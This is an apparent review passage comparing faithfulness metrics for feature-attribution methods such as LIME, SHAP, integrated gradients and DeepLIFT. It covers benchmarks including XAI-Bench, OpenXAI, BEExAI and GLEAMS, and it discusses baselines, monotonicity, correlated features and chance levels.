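AXE scored the protected feature between 0.955 and 1.000 and the foils between 0.680 and 0.765. In one credit case, perturbing the foil changed the output by 0.148 on average, but perturbing the protected feature changed it by only 0.032. A perturbation-based metric would therefore have given the false explanation the better score.

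This is good evidence that off-distribution behaviour can make perturbation tests misleading. AXE has its own difficulties, though, and this setting favours it because a single feature determined almost every real prediction.

Correlation is the most serious problem. AXE receives the dataset, the model's predictions and the explanations, but it never runs the model on a new input. If *x*₂ is a copy of *x*₁ and the model uses only *x*₁, both features give the same neighbours, so the explanations (1, 0) and (0, 1) get the same score. ROAR has the same problem with copies. An auditor could not use AXE to find out whether a lender's model uses race or a close proxy for it, but could find out by changing one and holding the other fixed.

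Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, use AXE to choose between models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions for different reasons. They claim that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. The claim holds for their test cases, but it can't hold in general, because two models that agree on every row give AXE identical data, even if one reads the protected feature and the other reads a perfect proxy. They would presumably answer that only behaviour on real data matters. That is reasonable for predicting decisions, but less so for establishing what caused them.

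AXE's chance level also depends on how often the model gives each answer. If a model approves 90% of applicants and its decisions are unrelated to some feature, a majority vote among five neighbours chosen by that feature still matches its decision about 89% of the time. The circularity argument also applies to AXE, since an explainer could search for the features that let neighbours predict best. Almost any metric can be maximised by some explanation, so what matters is whether the metric measures what the user wants to know.

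### How far the rankings move

Several experiments measure how much the choice of baseline changes results. In *AttributionLab* (2023), a test bed of artificial images and models, the background colour is (20, 20, 20) on a scale of 0 to 255, so the correct baseline is known. Integrated gradients and occlusion both passed a faithfulness test with this baseline but failed with (0, 0, 0), the usual default. Both colours are close to black and hard for a person to tell apart.

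In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) kept the attributions fixed and varied the metric's baseline, whereas the previous experiment varied the attribution method's baseline. They explained a ResNet-50 network's predictions for 2,000 ImageNet photographs with nine attribution methods and three control explainers. They then ranked all twelve with six faithfulness metrics from Quantus, including both the Arya and Nguyen versions of monotonicity, using four replacements for the removed pixels: black, white, random values between 0 and 1, and uniform values between the image's minimum and maximum.

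Their full-size Arya test nearly always failed, as expected with so many steps, so they reported the share of steps at which the probability rose. For most metrics they added 224 pixels at a time instead of one, giving 224 steps per image.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of method pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Twelve methods make 66 pairs. A τ of 0.9 means about three pairs switch order when the baseline changes, and a τ of 0.2 means about 26 do.

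- Selectivity, which removes square patches, was the most stable metric, with every τ above 0.85.
- For the other five, including Nguyen monotonicity, every τ was below 0.9.
- For Arya monotonicity and pixel flipping, some values were below 0.2.

The agreement between metrics also changed with the baseline. Arya monotonicity and pixel flipping had a τ of −0.67 with white as the baseline, which suggests that the two metrics tend to contradict each other, but −0.01 with uniform values, which suggests that they are unrelated.

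These values count a switch between two nearly equal methods the same as a switch between the best and the worst, so they may overstate the practical effect, but values below 0.2 are too low for a few near ties to explain. The baseline labels can also mislead if replacement happens after preprocessing, which gives each colour channel an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. In that case, "random" values between 0 and 1 produce mild noise slightly brighter than average, while "uniform" values cover the image's whole range. Stassin and colleagues recommend running faithfulness metrics with several baselines. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) similarly finds that the rankings of attribution methods produced by insertion and deletion curves are highly sensitive to the baseline.

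Some recent work follows this advice. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for a family of image models, chose the average colour as its main replacement in advance and repeated its test on 1,000 images using a blur instead. The method scored higher than integrated gradients with both replacements. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its metrics over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but it can hide a change in the ranking. On the Park function, the gradient averages 0.90 over the three removal rules and input times gradient averages 0.84, even though input times gradient does better when the replacement is zero.

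## Benchmarks on synthetic data with known answers

To remove a feature while preserving its correlations, an evaluator must know the feature's distribution given the remaining features. With real data, the evaluator can only estimate this distribution, and the estimate is poor wherever few rows resemble the input. Computing exact Shapley values requires such a distribution for every subset of features, or 2,048 subsets for a table with eleven columns. Synthetic data avoid the problem because whoever generates the data knows the distribution.

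### Calculating the answer

In XAI-Bench, Liu and colleagues mostly draw the features from a multivariate normal distribution in which each feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the features in *K* are known and those in *U* are not, the unknown ones are again normally distributed, with mean and covariance

$$\mu^* = \Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}x_K, \qquad \Sigma^* = \Sigma_{UU} - \Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}\Sigma_{KU}$$

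where the subscripts pick out blocks of the covariance matrix Σ. (The printed formula has a plus sign in the second expression, but knowing some features cannot make the others more uncertain.) For two features with a correlation of ρ, this means that once *x*₁ is known, *x*₂ averages ρ*x*₁.

For *f* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ at the input (1, 1), with ρ = 0.5, the output averages 0 when neither feature is known. When only *x*₁ is known, *x*₂ averages 0.5 and the output averages 2. When only *x*₂ is known, the output averages 2.5, and when both are known it is 3. Averaging each feature's marginal effect over the two orders in which the features can become known gives Shapley values of 1.25 for *x*₁ and 1.75 for *x*₂.

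| Correlation | Shapley values | Changes when *x*₂ comes first | Changes when *x*₁ comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 2, then 1 | 1, then 2 |
| 0.5 | (1.25, 1.75) | 2.5, then 0.5 | 2, then 1 |

With independent features, XAI-Bench monotonicity gives the correct ranking a score of 1 and the wrong one a score of 0, but with a correlation of 0.5, both get 1. This happens because the first feature also carries information about the second, so the first change is larger in either order. The Shapley values still distinguish the two rankings. Correlation can therefore make monotonicity less able to tell correct rankings from wrong ones, much as saturation does, even when the evaluator knows the distribution exactly.

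### How XAI-Bench generates its data

In the main experiments, every pair of features has the same correlation ρ, which Liu and colleagues set to five values, up to 0.99. They then calculate a label from five features using one of four formulas.

- The linear label is a weighted sum with weights 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- The nonlinear additive label is the sum of sin *x*₁, the absolute value of *x*₂, *x*₃² and *e* to the power *x*₄. It ignores *x*₅.
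- The piecewise constant label adds up step functions of the first three features and ignores the other two.
- The piecewise linear label uses one set of weights when the features add up to a positive number and the reverse of that set otherwise.

Each experiment rescales the labels to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, trains a linear regression, a decision tree or a small neural network on 1,000 rows, and explains the model's predictions for 100 more rows. Each result is an average over ten trials.

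Besides LIME and SHAP, the benchmark includes SHAPR, a Shapley method that allows for correlated features, and MAPLE, which fits local linear models. L2X looks for the subset of features with the most information about the output. It is at a disadvantage here because it is trained on 1,000 rows, whereas its developers used a million. breakDown adds features greedily, starting with the one with the greatest effect. The control explainer draws its scores from a standard normal distribution.

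Liu and colleagues use five metrics, including monotonicity. Their faithfulness metric is the Pearson correlation between the scores and the changes in output when each feature alone is unknown, so it resembles Nguyen monotonicity. Shapley correlation compares the scores with the exact Shapley values. Infidelity adds noise to the input and measures how badly the scores predict the change in output, so lower is better. The fifth metric, ROAR, retrains the model. The main text describes it as an area under a curve, but the appendix defines it as a retrained form of monotonicity, so its values are hard to compare with ROAR results from elsewhere.

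### What the benchmark found

These are the results for a neural network trained on nonlinear additive data with ρ = 0.5.

| Metric | Random | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | L2X | breakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.535 | 0.562 |
| Faithfulness | 0.002 | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.000 | 0.110 |
| ROAR | 0.380 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.365 | 0.329 |
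| Shapley correlation | 0.004 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.530 | −0.014 | −0.127 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.126 |

breakDown has the best monotonicity and the worst Shapley correlation. LIME has the third-best Shapley correlation, but its monotonicity is lower than that of random scores.

The monotonicity scores are also very close together. SHAPR scores 93% of the way from random to perfect on Shapley correlation, but only 5% of the way on monotonicity. breakDown gets the furthest of any method on monotonicity, at 8%. The standard deviations over the ten trials are about 0.02, so breakDown's lead of 0.037 over random scores is probably real, while SHAP's lead of 0.012 could easily be noise.

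Liu and colleagues attribute breakDown's result to its greedy procedure, which resembles the metric. That explanation doesn't fit their other experiments. They also built artificial versions of two real datasets, one on wine quality with 11 features and one on forest fires with 12. For each, they drew normally distributed features with the same covariance as the real ones. They labelled the artificial wines using the most similar real wines. When they explained a decision tree on the wine data, breakDown had the lowest monotonicity of any method, 0.493, compared with 0.529 for random scores.

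The other metrics also conflict with each other on the wine data. SHAPR has the highest Shapley correlation (0.945) but the lowest ROAR score (0.549), well below the 0.698 for random scores. A conflict between monotonicity and another metric therefore doesn't by itself show that monotonicity is the flawed one.

The effect of correlation is clearest for faithfulness, which generally falls as the correlation between features, ρ, rises. For a neural network on the linear data, most methods score above 0.9 when the features are independent, but LIME's score drops by as much as 90% when ρ reaches 0.99. MAPLE's score is steadier on the nonlinear additive and piecewise constant data, though it is much lower for decision trees than for the other models.

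### Why the scores stay near chance

One possible cause is that the benchmark sorts features by signed instead of absolute score. In the linear data with independent features, each contribution is as likely to be negative as positive. Sorting a perfect attribution by signed score puts the positive contributions in order from largest to smallest, as the metric requires, but then puts the negative ones from smallest to largest in absolute size, which is the reverse of what it requires. Averaged over many inputs, the perfect attribution scores ½, the same as a random order without ties. Sorting by absolute score would give it 1.

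A later paper, *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021), adds its own explainers to the benchmark and describes the metric as sorting by signed score. If this description matches the code, monotonicity scores near ½ are weak evidence of the quality of the attributions.

### LIME and SHAP in TrustyAI

TrustyAI is an open-source library for explaining automated business decisions. Its version of LIME works without training data, which a system built from hand-written rules may not have. Geada and colleagues compared their TrustyAI versions of LIME and SHAP with the official ones on nine combinations of dataset and model. They used seven metrics, including monotonicity, a retrained form of monotonicity, and two comparisons with exact Shapley values.

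Their LIME did better in 36 of the 63 comparisons and their SHAP in 37. Even if the comparisons were independent, a given one of two equally good programs would do better in at least 36 about 16% of the time, and in at least 37 about 10% of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, because several metrics evaluate the same attributions.

The advantage of TrustyAI's LIME comes entirely from the Shapley metrics, where it won 14 of 18 comparisons. It won 22 of 45 on the other five metrics. It had a clearer advantage in speed, running 1.8 to 3.7 times as fast as the official version. Geada and colleagues conclude that both versions of LIME and SHAP consistently produce good explanations. That is a fair summary over all the metrics, but a count of wins combines monotonicity with metrics that distinguish the methods much better.

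### Path methods on the same benchmark

*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) replaces the straight path of integrated gradients with a curved one. The method repeatedly changes the input to make the network's internal representation of it more like that of an example from another class. It uses the end of this path as the baseline and adds up the gradients along the path.

Zhuo and Ge tested IG² by using it to explain a small neural network on XAI-Bench's piecewise constant data with five independent features. They made the label binary with a threshold.

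| Method | Monotonicity | Faithfulness | Shapley correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.458 | −0.033 | −0.060 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.440 | 0.349 | 0.714 |
| Guided IG | 0.463 | 0.342 | 0.681 |
| Expected IG | 0.470 | 0.596 | 0.814 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.488 | 0.380 | 0.821 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.901 |
| IG² | 0.486 | 0.610 | 0.833 |

Guided IG uses the gradients to choose its path, and Expected IG averages over baselines drawn from the data. KernelSHAP has the highest Shapley correlation, as expected, because it estimates Shapley values by sampling. It also has the lowest monotonicity, below that of random scores. The features are independent here, so correlation between them cannot explain the discrepancy between KernelSHAP's Shapley correlation and its monotonicity.

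IG² has the best faithfulness and the best ROAR score, 0.377 compared with 0.332 for random scores. It is 0.002 behind DeepSHAP on monotonicity. Zhuo and Ge report no standard deviations for these results, so the order of the top two may be due to chance.

The random explainer scores below ½, possibly because of the threshold. The last features added often determine which side of the threshold the input falls on, and when they do, they produce larger changes than the features added earlier.

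The next table compares how monotonicity and Shapley correlation rank the methods, excluding the random explainer. The first three rows use results from Liu and colleagues, and the last row uses results from Zhuo and Ge.

| Data and model | Monotonicity, random | Monotonicity, real methods | Spearman correlation of the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear additive, network | 0.525 | 0.517 to 0.562 | −0.14 |
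| Simulated wine, tree | 0.529 | 0.493 to 0.551 | 0.83 |
| Simulated forest fires, tree | 0.537 | 0.527 to 0.598 | 0.50 |
| Piecewise constant, network | 0.458 | 0.435 to 0.488 | 0.03 |

Each correlation covers only five or six methods, so no single value is reliable. The monotonicity scores are more consistent in that they span a narrow range. LIME makes the largest gain over random scores, reaching 0.598 on the forest fire data, but this gain is just 13% of the distance from random to a perfect score. In all four experiments, at least one real method scores below random.

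### Nguyen monotonicity and known features

Nguyen monotonicity separates methods more clearly in the experiments in *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024). GLEAMS is an attribution method that divides the input space into boxes and fits a linear model inside each one. An input's attribution is the coefficients of the linear model for its box, so explaining another input requires no new runs of the original model.

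The main experiments use real datasets on wine, house prices and Parkinson's disease, but Visani and colleagues know part of the answer because they can restrict which features a model uses. They calculate three metrics.

1. Local monotonicity is Nguyen monotonicity with squared error, drawing the unknown feature uniformly from its range inside the input's box.
2. Global monotonicity draws it uniformly from the feature's whole range.
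3. Recall applies to a model trained on only some of the features. If the model uses six, recall is the share of those six among the six features with the largest absolute scores.

The table averages the results over the three datasets and two models: a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Partial dependence scores a feature by how the model's average prediction changes as the feature varies.

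| Method | Local monotonicity | Global monotonicity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Partial dependence | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| GLEAMS | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Partial dependence has the highest monotonicity in seven of the twelve comparisons and the lowest recall in all six recall comparisons. Visani and colleagues say its monotonicity is high because it measures each feature's effect on the predictions. The monotonicity metric also varies one feature at a time, which gives partial dependence a mild form of the circular advantage that occlusion has.

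Partial dependence found three of the six used features on the wine data, which has 11 features, and averaged 0.89 on global monotonicity for the neural network. The recall and the monotonicity score almost certainly describe different models, because an attribution with that recall cannot exceed 0.61 on Nguyen monotonicity if the other five features have no effect and no scores are tied. The results therefore don't show that an attribution can have high monotonicity while missing half the features a model uses.

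Scores also depend on the removal range. For XGBoost on the wine data, GLEAMS scores 0.51 locally and 0.36 globally, while partial dependence scores 0.56 locally and 0.70 globally. GLEAMS may score lower globally because coefficients fitted inside one box needn't describe the model outside it. But for the neural network on the house data, GLEAMS scores −0.19 even locally. Visani and colleagues attribute its weak results there to the larger number of features, which leaves too few sample points for accurate boxes.

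### Does the model use the intended features?

Knowing the formula behind the labels doesn't guarantee knowing which features a trained model uses. In *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for tabular data, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) take up this objection from Faber and colleagues. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but C is closely correlated with A, and D with B. A trained model may use C and D instead and still be accurate. If the label is A + B, the correlation within each pair is 0.99, and the A–C pair is independent of the B–D pair, a model that used only C and D would explain 98% of the variance. An attribution that gave all the credit to C and D would be right about that model, but a benchmark that took A and B as the answer would mark it wrong.

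Agarwal and colleagues direct this criticism at XAI-Bench, among others. It applies to any score that compares attributions with the formula for the labels. However, XAI-Bench uses the trained model's outputs to compute both its exact Shapley values and the changes that its monotonicity metric compares. If the model used C and D instead, both would reflect that. XAI-Bench uses the known distribution only to generate replacement values for missing features.

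Skipping training and explaining the known function directly, as Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez did with the Park function, can meet the objection because the formula is then the model. But a short formula lacks the small irregularities of a trained network, which may cause an attribution method to fail. Restricting the model's inputs, as in the recall test, keeps those irregularities and still guarantees that some features have no influence.

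Agarwal and colleagues instead design the data so that an accurate model has to use the intended features. Their generator, SynthGauss, works in three steps.

1. It creates well-separated clusters of points. Within each cluster, the features are independent and have a variance of 1.
2. For each cluster, it randomly chooses which features influence the label and how much weight each one gets.
3. It calculates each point's label from the weighted features of its cluster.

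Agarwal and colleagues argue that any accurate model trained on these data must follow the intended explanation, because no feature in a cluster can substitute for another. Independence prevents a model from using C and D in place of A and B. It also prevents the generator from testing how attribution methods handle correlated features, whereas XAI-Bench varies the correlation between features.

A feature with no weight within a cluster may still affect which cluster the model assigns a point to. If a metric removes the feature by replacing its value with one from another cluster, the output could change. Drawing the replacement from the same cluster would mostly avoid this.

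Both groups acknowledge that synthetic data may differ from real data. Liu and colleagues measured the difference for their wine simulation using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The divergence averaged 0.20 for the individual features and was 0.23 for the labels, which they consider a good fit.

### The missing test of zeros

Liu and colleagues, Zhuo and Ge, Geada and colleagues, and Visani and colleagues do not measure non-sensitivity in their experiments. Recall is the closest metric, but it only measures whether the features the model uses rank highest. An attribution can have perfect recall while giving every unused feature a nonzero score.

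XAI-Bench's data would suit the omitted metric well, because three of its four label formulas ignore at least one feature. The choice of model would matter, since the unused features will probably have a small influence on the output of a neural network trained on these data, while a feature has no influence on the output of a decision tree that never splits on it.

When features are correlated, such a test would also conflict with the benchmark's own Shapley values. These are conditional, so they assign nonzero values to some features the model doesn't use. An attribution that matched them perfectly would make a non-sensitivity error for each of those features.

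## Comparisons on models trained on real data

Most comparisons on real data replace a missing feature with a fixed baseline. This produces unrealistic inputs, but the results come from the kinds of model that people use in practice.

### Tabular data: BEExAI

Sithakoul and colleagues published the broadest of these comparisons in 2024. They trained XGBoost and a neural network with three layers of 128 neurons on about 50 public tables with 3 to 359 features. They explained the models' predictions for 1,000 test rows from each table and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. Their monotonicity metric is BEExAI's version of XAI-Bench monotonicity, with zero as the baseline.

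The example printed in full is Diamonds, a regression dataset with nine features. One of the methods, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes the differences back to the features. Another, Saliency, uses the plain gradient of the model's output with respect to each feature.

| Method | Monotonicity, network | Monotonicity, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
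| DeepLIFT | 0.975 | – |
| Saliency | 0.875 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.825 | – |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.825 | 0.900 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.775 | 0.825 |
| LIME | 0.700 | 0.675 |

Each score in the table is based on only 40 comparisons. BEExAI averages over all the rows before comparing features, so nine features give eight comparisons for each of the five seeds. Every score is a multiple of 1/40, as expected. DeepLIFT passed 39 comparisons and LIME passed 28. On the network, Shapley value sampling passed only two more than KernelSHAP.

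DeepLIFT and saliency have the highest monotonicity on the network but the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the same experiment. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction moves after removing the 30% of features that a method ranks highest. It is 0.110 for Shapley value sampling, 0.086 for DeepLIFT and 0.077 for saliency. Sufficiency is measured by keeping only the top 30%.

Monotonicity can disagree with these metrics because it depends only on whether successive gains shrink, not on how large they are. When features interact, different rankings can produce different gains. A ranking with gains of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gets a perfect score. One with gains of 7, 1, 2 and 0 scores only ⅔, although its top feature alone covers 70% of the distance to the full prediction, compared with 40% for the first ranking.

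The Diamonds results are also not typical of the other datasets. For XGBoost, Shapley value sampling had the highest monotonicity on over 70% of the datasets, though it was compared only with KernelSHAP and LIME. For the network, it came first on 33% of the datasets, DeepLIFT on 32%, and LIME, which came last on Diamonds, on 28%. Saliency, which came second on Diamonds, shared the remaining 7% with integrated gradients and KernelSHAP.

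### What would a random attribution score?

BEExAI offers random attributions and a random model as references for interpreting such scores. In BEExAI's tutorial *Get explainability metrics*, the developers build the random model by training the same kind of network on 100 rows with shuffled labels. Sithakoul and colleagues plot random attributions for sufficiency and comprehensiveness but report no monotonicity score for either reference. Both references are off by default in BEExAI's evaluation function.

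The chance level for Diamonds is probably below ½. In regression, BEExAI uses the absolute gap between the partial and the full prediction. Suppose that nine features make independent, normally distributed contributions with mean zero and equal variance. With *k* features missing, the average gap is proportional to √*k*. Adding features in random order then reduces the average gap from 3 to 2.83 at the first step and from 1 to 0 at the last. The gains grow at every step, so random attributions would fail every comparison, ignoring any effect of the faulty first point in BEExAI's code. If all the contributions had the same sign, the average gains would be equal and the chance level would be about ½. LIME's 0.70 may therefore be well above chance.

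The random model is less useful as a control for faithfulness. A network trained on shuffled labels still computes a function of its inputs, and a faithful attribution should describe that function as accurately as it describes a good model. High monotonicity on the random model would therefore not be evidence against an attribution method.

### A metric that repeats the method

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models trained on 32 classification datasets. Feature ablation is occlusion applied to tabular data, and in this study it replaced each feature's value with that feature's average.

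The study includes neither monotonicity nor non-sensitivity, but its Faithfulness Estimate metric is closely related to Nguyen monotonicity. Faithfulness Estimate changes one feature at a time and correlates the attributions with the resulting changes in the prediction. Another metric, Selectivity, removes features cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and lower values are better.

Pereira and colleagues group the results into ten bands by the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy. The table shows the average across the ten bands for inputs that all three models classified correctly. It also restores the usual sign of Faithfulness Estimate, which they had reversed so that lower values would be better on every metric.

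| Method | Faithfulness Estimate | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Feature ablation scores much higher than the other methods on Faithfulness Estimate, and Pereira and colleagues suggest this is because the method and the metric use similar perturbations. If both used the same baseline and the same output, the correlation would be exactly 1.

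The methods have nearly the same selectivity scores. Either their rankings are about equally good or the metric barely depends on the ranking. The study has no control explainer. Including one that assigns random attributions would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

The two surrogate-based methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, also used only 200 altered copies of the input per explanation, while the datasets had 93 features on average and as many as 1,776. With 1,776 features, a linear surrogate has more coefficients than samples, so many different sets of coefficients fit the samples equally well. Pereira and colleagues also suspect that LIME's kernel width, which determines how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from the original, contributed to its low scores. The low scores may therefore be due more to these settings than to the methods themselves.

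They report that explanations tend to be less faithful for inputs that all the models got wrong, especially with LIME. The averages over the bands fall only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.09 for LIME, from 0.42 to 0.40 for KernelSHAP, and from 0.88 to 0.87 for feature ablation.

### Intrusion alerts

In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) evaluated four methods for explaining a model that sorts security alerts from Tallinn University of Technology's network into important and irrelevant ones. The model, a recurrent network called an LSTM, classified 3,985 of 4,000 test alerts correctly. The researchers evaluated the methods on 2,000 alerts.

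| Method | Monotonicity | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 78.35% | 0.756 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.70% | 0.176 |
| SHAP (DeepSHAP version) | 64.45% | 0.396 |
| LIME | 59.55% | 0.421 |

The formula they give for monotonicity cannot have produced these percentages. It compares explanations of two inputs, as Chen's axiom does. The inputs are *x* and *x′*, where no feature of *x* is larger than the same feature of *x′*. If the attributions of any set of features add up to no more at *x* than at *x′*, then removing that set must lower the output by no more at *x* than at *x′*. This condition covers every subset of features, and their description of the data implies 42 features, which have about 4.4 trillion subsets.

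Their discussion of the results instead describes adding the features by importance and watching the class probability, which is Arya monotonicity. The reported percentages support this reading. A pass or fail test on 2,000 alerts can only produce multiples of 0.05%, and all four percentages are such multiples (1,191, 1,289, 1,474 and 1,567 passes). Four arbitrary percentages with two decimals would all be multiples of 0.05% about once in 625 times. Monotonicity is also the only metric for which the researchers give no standard deviation.

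If the test is Arya's and its 42 steps are independent, DeepLIFT's pass rate corresponds to a success rate of 99.4% per step and LIME's to 98.8%. Such high rates are plausible if steps that change nothing count as successes. When an alert lacks an attribute, such as a web address, the matching similarity feature is −1, which the researchers' scaling turns into 0. If the base value is also 0, restoring that feature changes nothing.

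The differences between the methods are too large to be sampling noise, since even the smallest gap, between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, is more than three standard errors. But they don't directly show which ranking is better, because a wrong ranking can pass Arya's test and the correct one can fail it when features interact.

DeepLIFT also ranks first on faithfulness correlation, which removes random groups of features. Integrated gradients rank last on it, despite coming second on monotonicity. DeepSHAP's position is odd too, because it is essentially DeepLIFT averaged over several reference inputs. The choice of reference may explain much of the 14-point gap between the two methods, although Kalakoti and colleagues do not state the base values that their metric uses.

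The paper's other evidence for DeepLIFT is that its top features overlap most with five features that the university's security analysts picked. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

*SoK* (2022), an older review of explanation methods in security analytics, found the same order, with monotonicity scores of 0.271 for both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, 0.139 for the gradient, 0.012 for SHAP and 0.002 for LIME. It labels these results only "Monotonicity", and their meaning depends on which version of the metric it used. LIME's score would mean that its ranking is unrelated to the measured effects if the score is a rank correlation, or that 0.2% of its explanations pass if it is a pass rate. Even good rankings can have a low pass rate when there are many features.

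### Images

On images, occlusion again does best when the metric works the way occlusion does. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compares attribution methods on three sets of satellite and aerial images. Occlusion has the highest Faithfulness Estimate, averaging 0.73. On IROF, which removes image segments cumulatively in order of importance, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT score highest, with 0.61. Feature ablation also lost its advantage when Pereira and colleagues switched from Faithfulness Estimate to Selectivity.

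Occlusion's good results don't all come from this resemblance. Saifullah and colleagues used a much wider range of metrics and also found it the most faithful method overall for document models. But in *SoK*, occlusion scored well on faithfulness while its explanations were poor in the qualitative analysis.

Class activation maps are hard to compare with other methods pixel by pixel. *NObSP* (2026) argues that changing single pixels does not suit the coarse resolution of these maps, and evaluates them by deleting whole regions instead. It also concludes that no single metric is neutral across attribution families. For example, a map stretched from a 14 × 14 grid to 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 scores that all derive from 196 values. Interpolation determines the order of pixels within a cell, yet Nguyen monotonicity, a rank correlation, would give that order as much weight as any other part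 of the ranking.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) includes Nguyen monotonicity among its metrics for image models, but cautions that the metric's perturbations match visual features less well than the square-patch replacements used in the paper's infidelity metric.

### Results by family

The table below shows these results alongside two from earlier sections, the GLEAMS comparison and the single news excerpt. DeepLIFT appears with the path methods because it also divides the difference from a reference input. Cells with two values list integrated gradients before DeepLIFT, Shapley value sampling before KernelSHAP, or gradient before input times gradient.

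| Study and model | Metric version | Gradient | Path | Shapley | Surrogate (LIME) | Occlusion | Activation map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sithakoul and colleagues, Diamonds, network | XAI-Bench, averaged over rows first, zero baseline | 0.875 | 0.825, 0.975 | 0.825, 0.775 | 0.700 | – | – |
| Sithakoul and colleagues, Diamonds, XGBoost | same | – | – | 0.900, 0.825 | 0.675 | – | – |
| Kalakoti and colleagues, alerts, LSTM | Arya pass rate, inferred from the results | – | 73.7%, 78.4% | 64.5% | 59.6% | – | – |
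| *SoK*, security models | labelled only "Monotonicity" | 0.139 | 0.271, 0.271 | 0.012 | 0.002 | – | – |
| Visani and colleagues, three tables | Nguyen, uniform draws, local range | – | – | 0.55 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, one news excerpt | Nguyen | 0.00, 0.35 | 0.20 | – | – | – | – |
| Pereira and colleagues, 32 tables | Faithfulness Estimate (related metric) | – | – | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.88 | – |
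| *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, images | Faithfulness Estimate (related metric) | – | – | – | – | 0.73 | – |
| same images | IROF (related metric) | – | 0.61 (DeepLIFT) | – | – | – | 0.61 |

The most consistent pattern is that LIME has the lowest score in every row where it appears, for all three kinds of monotonicity and for Faithfulness Estimate. One likely cause is that LIME's explanations are short. On Diamonds, its surrogate gives most of the weight to a couple of features, which leaves the order of the rest close to arbitrary. But LIME's low rank is only a tendency, since it came first on 28% of BEExAI's datasets with the network.

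DeepLIFT is first or tied for first in all three studies that report monotonicity for it. Two of those studies used security data, and DeepLIFT has no clear lead over Shapley value sampling in BEExAI's full benchmark. Path methods beat Shapley methods on both sets of security models, but integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling tie on the Diamonds dataset.

The plain gradient ranks second of six methods on Diamonds, third of five in *SoK*, and last on the news excerpt. BEExAI's frequencies suggest that the gradient's good result on Diamonds is an exception.

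### Do the results match the definitions?

The evidence for occlusion's expected advantage on Nguyen monotonicity is good but mostly indirect. Occlusion scores highest on Faithfulness Estimate for both tables and images, and loses that lead when features are removed cumulatively. The closest result for Nguyen monotonicity is in the GLEAMS comparison, where partial dependence, which also varies one feature at a time, had the highest average scores.

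The definition of non-sensitivity implies that dense attributions should score almost perfectly when nearly every feature has some influence. Sithakoul et al., Kalakoti et al. and Pereira et al. did not measure non-sensitivity. Pereira et al. left out axiomatic metrics as a group because many suit only certain classes of methods. That is a weak reason to omit non-sensitivity, which requires only the attribution scores and the model's outputs.

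BEExAI's sparseness scores give some idea of what such a test would find. Sparseness measures how concentrated an attribution is, and equals 1 − *m*/9 when *m* of nine features share the attribution equally and the others get zero. On the Diamonds network, LIME's sparseness of 0.79 corresponds to about two features sharing the attribution, and saliency's 0.44 corresponds to five. If the network responds to all nine features, each exact zero is a non-sensitivity error, so an attribution with only two nonzero features would make seven errors. LIME's actual count could be lower, because sparseness doesn't distinguish a tiny score from zero.

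The gap would be far larger for images. If every pixel of a 224 × 224 image affected the model's output, a gradient map without exact zeros would score 0, while a Grad-CAM map that is zero over half the image would score 25,088.

### Why the scores cannot be pooled

Averaging the scores by family would be misleading. Across the table rows that report some form of monotonicity, LIME averages 0.46 and the plain gradient 0.34, but the gradient scored higher than LIME in both studies that tested the two. LIME's average is higher because it appears in more of the rows where every method scores high.

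The scores also have different units and chance levels, and in BEExAI's version the chance level can differ between regression and classification. Expressing each score as a share of the distance from a random score to a perfect one would help, but only if each study tested random attributions.

Studies that share a metric version can still use different baselines, even when they use the same word for them. BEExAI's tutorial scales each numerical feature to a normal distribution, so zero is the feature's median. The intrusion study scales features to the range from 0 to 1, so zero is the smallest value in the data. Removing a feature by setting it to zero therefore replaces it with a typical value in the tutorial and an extreme value in the intrusion study.

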